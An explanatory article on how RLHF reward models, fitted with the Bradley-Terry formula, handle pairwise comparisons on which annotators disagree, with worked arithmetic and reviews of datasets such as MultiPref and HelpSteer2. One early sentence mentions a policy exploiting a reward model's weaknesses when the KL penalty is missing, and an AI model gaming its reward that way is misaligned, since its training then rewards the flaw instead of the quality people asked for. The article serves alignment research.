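# How reward models handle comparisons on which people disagree

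## Reward models and what a pairwise comparison records

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to train the language model itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give politeness, tone and creativity as examples, because there is no single correct response for a model to copy and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

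The judgement is therefore usually a comparison. An annotator, a person who compares or rates responses to produce training data, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Annotators may disagree, and what a reward model can learn from this depends on how much of the disagreement the developers kept.

### The three steps

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the steps in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* for the task of summarising Reddit posts. They started from a language model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

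The researchers first sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model, the initial model and the original human-written summary. They then sent pairs of summaries to hired annotators, who chose the better one in each pair. The dataset they released contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

Next they built the reward model by taking the fine-tuned language model, adding a final layer that outputs one number, and training the result to give the chosen summary a higher number than the rejected one. A reward model that gives each response a single number is called a point-estimate reward model.

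The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The score is not the whole reward, however:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the response under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

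The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those on which the reward model performed well. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

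Developers can then collect fresh comparisons from the new policy and repeat the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pipeline in production as ongoing and rarely a single pass. (Many surveys describe the same work but count the initial fine-tuning as stage one and include the comparisons in the reward-model stage.) The annotators' votes are not used directly to train the policy, so their disagreements affect it only through the reward model's score.

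Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) derives this method from the known form of the best policy for any reward under a KL penalty. Because of that form, β times the log ratio in the formula above can replace the score, and developers can train the policy with the same loss they would otherwise have used to train the reward model.

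### Where learned reward models remain in use

For mathematics and code, developers now often need no learned reward model, because a program can check the answer or run the tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that general-purpose training has no such check and still depends on learned reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on the open model of that name, describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. A generative reward model is a language model that reasons about a response before judging it. The developers trained theirs on pairs of responses with human-preference-style labels and the usual loss, and they convert its confidence into a win rate with the same formula that point-estimate reward models use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also retains an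 RLHF stage that draws on public collections of human preferences.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports dropping point-estimate reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the language model itself judges responses with the help of rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual rubric reward as a weighted sum of one score per criterion. Somebody still has to set the weights, and people who disagree about whether completeness matters more than brevity will set them differently.

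### The Bradley-Terry formula

In an invented example, five annotators compare two correct answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" The short answer is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." The long answer gives the same times, then explains how egg size and altitude change them, recommends a bowl of iced water and ends with advice on peeling. Three annotators choose the long answer and two choose the short one. This is a split vote, and the long answer's vote share, the fraction of annotators who preferred it, is 0.6.

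Length is a good test case because people can reasonably disagree about it. Stiennon and colleagues noted that in their summarization task, a shorter or longer summary might be better depending on the desired trade-off between conciseness and coverage. Real pairs usually differ in more than one way. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The longer answer won, but we can't tell from the label alone whether it won for being up to date, for its caution or for its length.

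To turn votes into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(long preferred to short) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap), where gap = score of long − score of short

The right-hand side is the logistic function, often written σ(gap). *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) gives an older form of the formula that is easier to read. Each item has a positive strength, and the ratio of two strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A score is the logarithm of a strength, so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0 means even odds, or 50%. Odds of three to two, or 60%, correspond to a gap of ln(1.5) = 0.405, and odds of four to one, or 80%, correspond to a gap of ln(4) = 1.386.

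The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to the scores of both egg answers would change none of them, so the comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly. For one vote it is

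loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average over all votes as small as possible. For the egg question the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Score gap (long minus short) | Predicted share for long | Loss on a vote for long | Loss on a vote for short | Average over the five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
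| 0.405 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 1.386 | 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.778 |

The average is lowest at a gap of 0.405, where the predicted share equals the vote share. So the formula can represent a 60–40 split if it is fitted to all five votes.

The formula cannot represent who cast the votes. Liu and colleagues point out that it implicitly gives every annotator the same preference mechanism. It therefore treats the five annotators as five tosses of one coin that lands on "long" 60% of the time, and it cannot represent two people who would choose the short answer every time. DPO uses the same formula and so makes the same assumption.

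### From votes to labels

The cheapest way to gather labels is to show each pair to one annotator, which leaves a single vote on the egg question. If the five annotators are typical, that vote goes to the long answer with probability 0.6 and to the short answer with probability 0.4. Either way, the record looks the same as one for a pair on which everybody agrees. Showing the pair to several annotators reveals the vote share but costs several times as much.

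Developers who have several votes must then decide what to store. A hard label names one winner, often by majority vote: here, "long". A soft label keeps the vote share: here, 0.6. With a soft label the loss becomes

loss = −0.6 × log σ(gap) − 0.4 × log σ(−gap)

which is the last column of the table. Storing the five votes as five separate rows, each with its own hard label, comes to the same thing, because the average over the rows is the same expression. A majority vote deletes the second term. What remains is the loss for a unanimous pair, and a three-to-two result becomes indistinguishable from five to nil.

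Annotators can also give a strength rating, which records how much better they think the chosen response is, such as "slightly" or "much". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that a pairwise comparison without one may hide the intensity of a preference. Three people who slightly prefer the long egg answer and two who strongly dislike it produce the same votes as three who strongly prefer it and two who slightly dislike it. A tie option lets an annotator judge the two responses equally good. The Bradley-Terry model allows only two outcomes, so it cannot represent a tie, but Firth and colleagues describe an extension from 1970 that adds a tie as a third outcome. A tie is a single annotator's judgement, so it differs from a split vote, which can occur even when no annotator thinks the responses are equally good.

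Researchers can remove some disagreement before anyone votes. Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often annotators agreed with researchers. To limit the influence of length, they also kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. These measures are sensible when researchers know what they want, but they also mean that high agreement partly reflects the instructions. If the egg annotators had been told to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, they might all have voted for the short one, even though three of them still privately wanted the long one.

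### Four things an even vote can mean

The closest split among five people is three to two, and at least four quite different situations could produce it.

All five people may find the two egg answers equally good and choose more or less at random because the form requires a choice. A score gap near zero then describes their preferences correctly, and it hardly matters which answer the policy learns to give.

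Suppose three of the five annotators are new to cooking and want the explanation, while the other two are standing at the stove and want the number. Each would vote the same way again next week. When sizeable groups hold firm, opposite preferences like these, the two responses form a divisive pair. A reward gap of 0.405 reproduces the vote share here too, but it doesn't match the preference of any of the five annotators. A reward model fitted only to the two at the stove would score the short answer much higher, and one fitted only to the beginners would score it much lower.

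The annotators may have made mistakes. Perhaps all five would favour the long answer after a careful reading, but two of them skimmed. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model this, in which each annotator has a reliability factor that multiplies the score gap. At a factor of zero, the annotator is equally likely to choose either response, and as the factor grows, the choices follow the scores more closely. If the true gap is 1.386 and the annotators' factor is 0.29, the effective gap is about 0.40, and a response that careful readers would choose 80% of the time wins only 60% of the votes. Widening the gap again is the right correction for skimmers, but it is badly wrong for the cooks at the stove, because it would treat their votes as noise around somebody else's preference. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency as ways in which annotators differ,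 but having different values doesn't make an annotator less reliable.

There may also be too few votes to tell how divided people are. Suppose that 80% of all potential annotators prefer the long answer. A random panel of five will still split three to two, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. If three of five annotators prefer the long answer, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 95%.

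Adding annotators solves only the problem of having too few votes. If a thousand votes split evenly, the vote share is 0.5 whether they came from a thousand people who do not care or from two opposing groups of five hundred. To tell indifference from firm disagreement, developers need a tie option, strength ratings or some knowledge of who voted for what. To tell mistakes from convictions, they can show the same person the same pair twice, since people should repeat a choice they believe in but usually won't repeat a mistake. Further analysis of the existing comparisons is a poor substitute for collecting this information. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

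## How often people disagree about responses, and why

Most public preference datasets include only one vote or one combined label per pair, so they can't be used to measure how often votes split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual votes behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Most prompts in both datasets come from real chatbot users.

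MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each. The annotators chose one response or declared a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each. They scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as significant. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement that the original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

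A pair counts as "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. If three people slightly preferred the long egg answer and two slightly preferred the short one, the pair would not count, but it would if one of those two strongly preferred the short answer. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. A stricter definition, which requires one annotator to strongly prefer the first response and another to strongly prefer the second, covers 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These pairs are the most likely to be divisive, although one strong vote on each side doesn't show that a sizeable group holds each view.

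Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two annotators who each choose the first response half of the time would disagree on half of all pairs by chance. If they actually disagree on 30%, κ is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted version that counts each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so a disagreement between opposite ends of a five-point scale counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one step. They found a κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so weighted disagreement was 73% of the chance level in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2.

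### Disagreement in other datasets

The disagreement rate depends heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but named opposite winners in only 10% of cases. In the rest, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref without the filter for slight preferences. Each pair had four annotators, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

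Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% among three PhD students with interests in computer science, who labelled 300 pairs of Chinese responses. This is higher than the 60–75% it quotes for comparison, but the students may share tastes because their backgrounds are so similar.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected more votes than most in *Artificial Hivemind*, with 25 annotators for each of 500 pairs. They measured the spread of votes as entropy, which is zero when everybody picks the same option and highest when the votes split evenly across all of them. The values clustered towards the high end, and on some pairs the votes split almost evenly. However, they deliberately chose open-ended requests with no single right answer, so people probably disagree less about responses in ordinary chatbot use.

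The largest source on differences between countries is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, two of which expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction, so training one model per country would leave much of the disagreement in place. Some of the spread must be chance, because each person's position on a given dimension of values is based on about seven choices. The same team released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten annotators responded to each of 2,582 prompts.

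### What annotators disagree about

To find out why votes split, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs, and they add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | The question that divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
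| Task | Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt is right? | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail is wanted? | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings? | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing? | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise should the answer assume? | 10% | 10% |
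| Refusals | Safety | Is the request safe to answer? | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Should the model say it can't do this? | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Is an answer better than a refusal? | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better? | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | Is there a mistake, and how much does it matter? | 14% | 24% |

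Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators were split between a 356-word answer listing factors to consider and a 53-word answer saying it depends on the person. An underspecified task can also divide people who would agree if they knew what the user wanted. When a HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust and scalable database, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Asking the user what they meant would probably resolve that disagreement.

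It would not settle many of the disputes over refusals. When one user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one model declined and the other called the question fascinating and began to answer. Annotators who disagree over that pair may well disagree about what chatbots ought to do. Refusals matter far more in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset. The zeros for HelpSteer2 show how strongly such percentages depend on the prompts.

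The reasons people disagree also depend on the responses, since annotators can only disagree about differences they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to offer spiritual comfort, and others secular comfort. When they sampled four responses to a prompt from a single model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. If every candidate is secular, the annotators may still disagree about length, but the data won't show their disagreement about religion. The way language models write may therefore partly explain why verbosity is the most common reason for disagreement.

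Three members of Zhang and colleagues' team tested the list of causes by labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their κ was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping sets. That is fair agreement for a ten-way judgement, but with samples this small, a figure such as 38% could easily be off by ten points.

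### Preference or noise

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. If they are right, developers who treat the minority's votes as mistakes are discarding real preferences.

The list of causes only partly supports this. The "errors" it lists are errors in the responses, and it doesn't include careless or unstable votes. If one annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, the split would still look like a dispute about verbosity. The list shows what reasonable people could disagree about in these pairs, but not whether the dissenters would vote the same way again.

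Random mistakes alone could produce many split votes. Suppose everyone prefers the same response, but each annotator has a 10% chance of voting for the other one by mistake. Four annotators would then disagree on 34% of pairs, which is not far from MultiPref's 39%. The comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues removed pairs with only slight preferences and because some annotators voted for ties. Still, we can't infer how much people's preferences differ from the share of diverging pairs alone.

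Researchers sometimes require more votes per item to guard against accidental errors. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotations, because a single dissenting vote among three may be a misclick. It cites an estimate that two such mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one, which fits an error rate of about 1%. If the error rate were 10%, mistakes would make three–one splits among four annotators only six times as common as two–two splits.

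Differences between groups of annotators can also arise by chance, so they aren't necessarily better evidence of real preferences. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Chance could explain that rate, because if all four votes on every pair came from one population split 80–20, the two groups would disagree on about 11% of the pairs where each was unanimous.

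How often individual annotators are inconsistent therefore matters a great deal. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in data on chatbots. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those cases (20%). They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% unless a few very consistent people supplied most of the cases.

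The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and in 17% of cases the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion and answered because the form required one. In their clearest example, an annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed another 14 to "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems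 relevant. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

Annotators' inconsistency may not cancel out in the average. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because anyone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. It could also remove people who sincerely hold more permissive views.

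All of these are ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this directly on a small scale. Participants chose between two answers to one of their own past queries, and one of the answers drew on stored personal details. After three days, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. This supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to set aside splits made up only of slight preferences. Ten people is a very small sample, though, and some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

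Noise, then, probably explains more of the split votes than Zhang and colleagues allow, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Xu and Jurgens review studies in which moral values and political attitudes predict how people label offensive language, although these effects fade on less socially charged tasks. Reward models trained on individual votes can also predict, somewhat better than chance, which pairs will divide people. They could not do that if the splits came only from mistakes spread evenly over all pairs.

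### What repeated judgements would settle

Suppose a large population splits 60–40 over the two egg answers. If everyone holds a firm preference, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and each person always repeats their earlier vote. If instead everyone is undecided and picks the long answer with probability 0.6, two people still agree 52% of the time, but each person repeats their earlier vote only 52% of the time.

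If all disagreement were noise of this kind, people would agree with strangers as often as they agree with themselves. The gap between the two rates measures how much people's lasting preferences differ. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't be used this way, because each participant judged answers to their own queries and nobody else judged those answers. Jha notes that no two annotators in PRISM rated the same item either. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates an output twice. These datasets therefore generally lack the comparison needed to test Zhang and colleagues' claim.

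Checking whether annotators give the same answer twice need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers a usable design, in which annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. The delay makes it harder to remember the first answer, and the reversal exposes people who favour whichever response comes first. Those annotators were rating how similar two responses were, and no repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point out of five, which suggests that people can be consistent when the question is narrow.

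Annotators may disagree because they interpret the question differently, and a retest cannot detect this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their original vote when retested, so their disagreement would look like a firm difference in preference, even though clearer instructions might have removed it.

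## How training turns a split vote into a clear winner

A score gap of 0.405 would exactly reproduce the three-to-two vote on the egg question. Training settles on that gap only if the label records the vote share. If the label records only the winner, training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs.

### What the loss does to one pair

Training changes the reward model in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. The slope of the loss at the current score gap determines how hard a pair pushes its own gap up or down. Let p be the long answer's share in the label, so that p is 1 for a hard label and 0.6 for a soft one. The loss for the pair is then

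loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

The slope of log σ(gap) is 1 − σ(gap), and the slope of log σ(−gap) is −σ(gap). Substituting both and simplifying gives a slope of σ(gap) − p. Training moves against the slope, so

push on the gap = p − σ(gap)

The push is therefore the share in the label minus the share that the reward model predicts.

| Score gap (long minus short) | Predicted share for long | Push under the majority label | Push under the soft label |
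|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.405 | 60% | +0.40 | 0 |
| 1.386 | 80% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2.944 | 95% | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| 4.595 | 99% | +0.01 | −0.39 |

With the soft label, the push falls to zero when the gap reaches 0.405, and training shrinks the gap if it grows beyond that. With the majority label, the push is still 0.4 at that gap. It weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

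When training uses all five votes and the gap is 0.405, each of the three votes for the long answer pushes the gap up by 0.4, and each of the two votes for the short answer pushes it down by 0.6. The pushes total 1.2 in each direction, so they cancel. Using just the majority vote removes the downward pushes, so training only pushes the gap up.

Suppose training starts from a gap of zero and each step moves the gap by exactly the push. Under the majority label, the predicted share for the long answer would be about 91% after ten steps and 99% after a hundred. Under the soft label, the gap would be about 0.38 after ten steps and would then level off at 0.405.

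Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use sports teams to explain a condition that Ford proved in 1957. The formula has finite best-fitting strengths only if nobody can divide the teams into two groups such that one group won every game between them. Two responses with a single hard label never meet this condition, because the winner forms one group and the loser the other. The best-fitting probability that the winner is preferred is therefore 1. Butler and Whelan add that the usual step-by-step fitting methods then converge slowly, if at all. One vote for the short answer in the training data would make the best-fitting gap finite.

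Real reward models don't end up with infinite gaps, for two reasons. First, developers stop training early. Zhang and colleagues, for example, checked their reward models every quarter of a pass through the data and kept the best version. Second, the model scores every pair with the same parameters, so widening the gap on the egg question also changes the scores of other responses, and training on other pairs may narrow the gap again. Under a majority label, the final gap for the egg question then depends on when training stopped and what else was in the dataset, but not on how close the vote was.

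### One label per pair

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. A single vote can't show a split, so any disagreement is missing from these datasets before training begins.

A reward model can still learn the split from many similar pairs. For example, suppose 1,000 cooking questions each have a long and a short correct answer, a different person judges each pair, and 600 people choose the long answer. If the model gives every pair the same score gap, 600 votes push the gap up and 400 push it down, and the pushes cancel when the predicted share for the long answer is 60%. Single votes from randomly chosen annotators therefore lead, on average, to the same gap as soft labels. This no longer holds if the model memorises the pairs. A large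 network that passes over the data many times can find some detail in each pair that fits its one vote, and its predictions on those pairs then drift towards 0% or 100%.

Majority votes exaggerate the preference among annotators. Suppose now that five people judge each of the 1,000 questions and the developers store only the winner. If, on every question, 60% of all potential annotators prefer the long answer, it wins on 68% of the questions, and the reward model learns that figure instead of 60%. Larger panels widen the gap between the two figures.

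| Annotators per question | Questions on which "long" wins | Score gap that fits those labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.7 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.9 |

A developer who pays for more annotators and then takes a majority vote learns more reliably which response is more popular. But the reward model's predicted preference will be further from the vote share than if one person had judged each comparison. This is a good reason to keep the individual votes wherever they exist.

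Even with every vote in hand, the formula has only one way to express disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe how the Bradley-Terry model absorbs disagreement by shrinking the score gap. A small gap is also how it expresses that two responses are about equally good. Khorasani and colleagues show the problem by giving each prompt its own noise scale, q, which measures how variable people's choices are:

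P(long preferred to short) = σ((reward of long − reward of short) ÷ q)

A reward difference of 0.405 with q = 1 and a difference of 4.05 with q = 10 both predict a 60–40 vote. The votes determine only the ratio of the reward difference to q, and ordinary training sets q to 1 for every prompt. So even a reward model that has learned the egg vote perfectly won't distinguish two nearly identical answers from two very different ones that divide people.

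### What reward models predict on divided pairs

The arithmetic for one pair suggests that keeping every vote should at least produce smaller gaps for pairs on which annotators disagree than for pairs on which they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, treating each label as a separate example. They then ran the models on 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

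They sorted these pairs by how the annotators voted. In high-agreement pairs, nobody rejected the response the majority chose. In agreed ties, most annotators called the two responses equally good. Diverging pairs meet the looser definition given earlier, and strongly diverging pairs meet the stricter one.

For each pair, the researchers recorded the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response would beat the other. The table gives the average probabilities for MultiPref, each with the corresponding score gap in brackets.

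| Pairs in MultiPref | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| High-agreement | 0.786 (1.30) | 0.669 (0.70) |
| Agreed ties | 0.663 (0.68) | 0.580 (0.32) |
| Diverging | 0.798 (1.37) | 0.663 (0.68) |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 (1.52) | 0.690 (0.80) |

The model trained on majority labels was about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. It was slightly more confident on the diverging pairs, but the difference is too small to mean much. If the held-out pairs are typical of the dataset, only about 195 of them were diverging and about 55 strongly diverging.

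The model's confidence on diverging pairs was also too high in absolute terms. Four people judged each MultiPref pair, and at least one person chose each response in a diverging pair, so neither response could get more than 75% of the votes. The model's average prediction for these pairs was almost 80%.

Training on every label brought the model's average confidence close to its overall rate of agreement with annotators. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the response each model scored higher matched an individual annotator's choice. The model trained on majority labels matched 66% of the time, although its average confidence was near 79% on both high-agreement and diverging pairs. The model trained on every label matched 65% of the time, and its average confidence was about 67% on both kinds of pair.

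But it still did not separate the two kinds of pair, because confidence fell just as much on pairs where people agreed as on pairs where they didn't. The corresponding score gaps roughly halved in all four rows, and shrinking every gap by the same factor adds no information about which pairs divide people. A developer could cancel the change by halving β, the strength of the KL penalty, since halving both the scores and the penalty leaves the best policy the same.

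The measure makes confidence look somewhat higher than it is. It always uses the response the model scores higher, so it can't fall below 0.5, and random variation in the scores pushes it up. If the score gaps were pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average would be about 0.675. The 0.663 on agreed ties therefore doesn't show a consistent preference for anything. For the same reason, the figures for diverging pairs don't show whether the model scored the majority's or the minority's choice higher. Even score gaps caused by noise affect the policy, because training rewards the higher-scoring response whether or not there was a good reason for its score.

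The HelpSteer2 results are less stark. With majority labels, the model's average confidence fell slightly, from 0.751 on high-agreement pairs to 0.722 on diverging ones. Average confidence was 0.67 on pairs that people agreed were ties. When every label was kept, confidence on high-agreement pairs dropped only slightly, to 0.72.

HelpSteer2 annotators had rated each response from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues could also train a reward model to predict the rating directly. With aggregated labels, the model's predicted ratings for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 on high-agreement pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on strongly diverging ones. This was the clearest separation among their point-estimate models. These figures deserve less weight than the rest because they come from the conference version of the paper, and another version gives different ones for this type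 of model.

The researchers also tried two much larger reward models that other teams had released, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley-Terry model, had an average confidence of 0.84 on high-agreement pairs and 0.76 on agreed ties. This means it typically predicted about a three-to-one vote on pairs that most people called equal. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives another reason to distrust these probabilities. Its researchers used the same Skywork model to simulate annotators, but first recalibrated its predictions because they suspected that open reward models were overconfident. Recalibration brought the predictions closer to the observed preferences.

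### Why keeping every vote did not separate the pairs

One possible explanation is that scores learned from pairs where people agree carry over to pairs where they disagree, through shared features such as length. Zhang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, but a small example shows how it would work.

Suppose that a dataset contains 100 pairs, each with a long and a short response. In 80 of them, everyone prefers the long response because the short one leaves out something that the user asked for. The other 20 resemble the egg question: both responses are complete, and people split 60–40 in favour of the long one. A reward model that looked only at length would have to give all 100 pairs the same gap. The average vote share for the long response is

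0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%

and the gap that fits it is 2.44. The reward model would therefore predict a 92% vote for the long egg answer, even though developers had kept every vote and the true share was 60%. With majority labels the long response wins all 100 pairs, and the gap has no limit at all.

This kind of sharing also makes reward models efficient. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares two ways of learning from the same number of annotations, using a toy example in which each of several responses has a true score. A reward model can estimate a response's score from every comparison that includes it. A model without scores has to learn each pair from that pair's annotations alone, so its predictions can be less accurate. The example assumes that one score per response describes people's preferences correctly. If some pairs divide people and others don't, pooling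 can make the model more certain about the divided pairs because people agree on the others. The toy example pools comparisons of the same responses, but the hypothesis requires pooling across different prompts, which a neural network does through the features it has learned.

The MultiPref figures fit the hypothesis. If a reward model puts weight on length and detail, training on every vote would lower that weight and shrink the score gaps across all types of pairs, which is roughly what happened. The hypothesis would also explain why strongly diverging pairs had the largest gaps and agreed ties the smallest. Annotators who feel strongly in opposite directions are probably looking at two very different responses, which are likely to get very different scores. In ties, the responses are more alike. The score gap may therefore measure how much two responses differ in ways that usually matter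 to people, and depend little on whether people agree about those differences in a particular case.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't force this to happen. The reward model receives the prompt as well as the response, so it could learn to give extra detail a lot of weight when the short answer is incomplete and little when both answers are complete. An 8-billion-parameter network could certainly represent this rule, but about 10,000 pairs may be too few to learn it from. If so, more data with individual votes would help. A direct test would be to remove the unanimous pairs that length decides, retrain the reward model and check whether the gaps shrink on pairs where people disagree about length.

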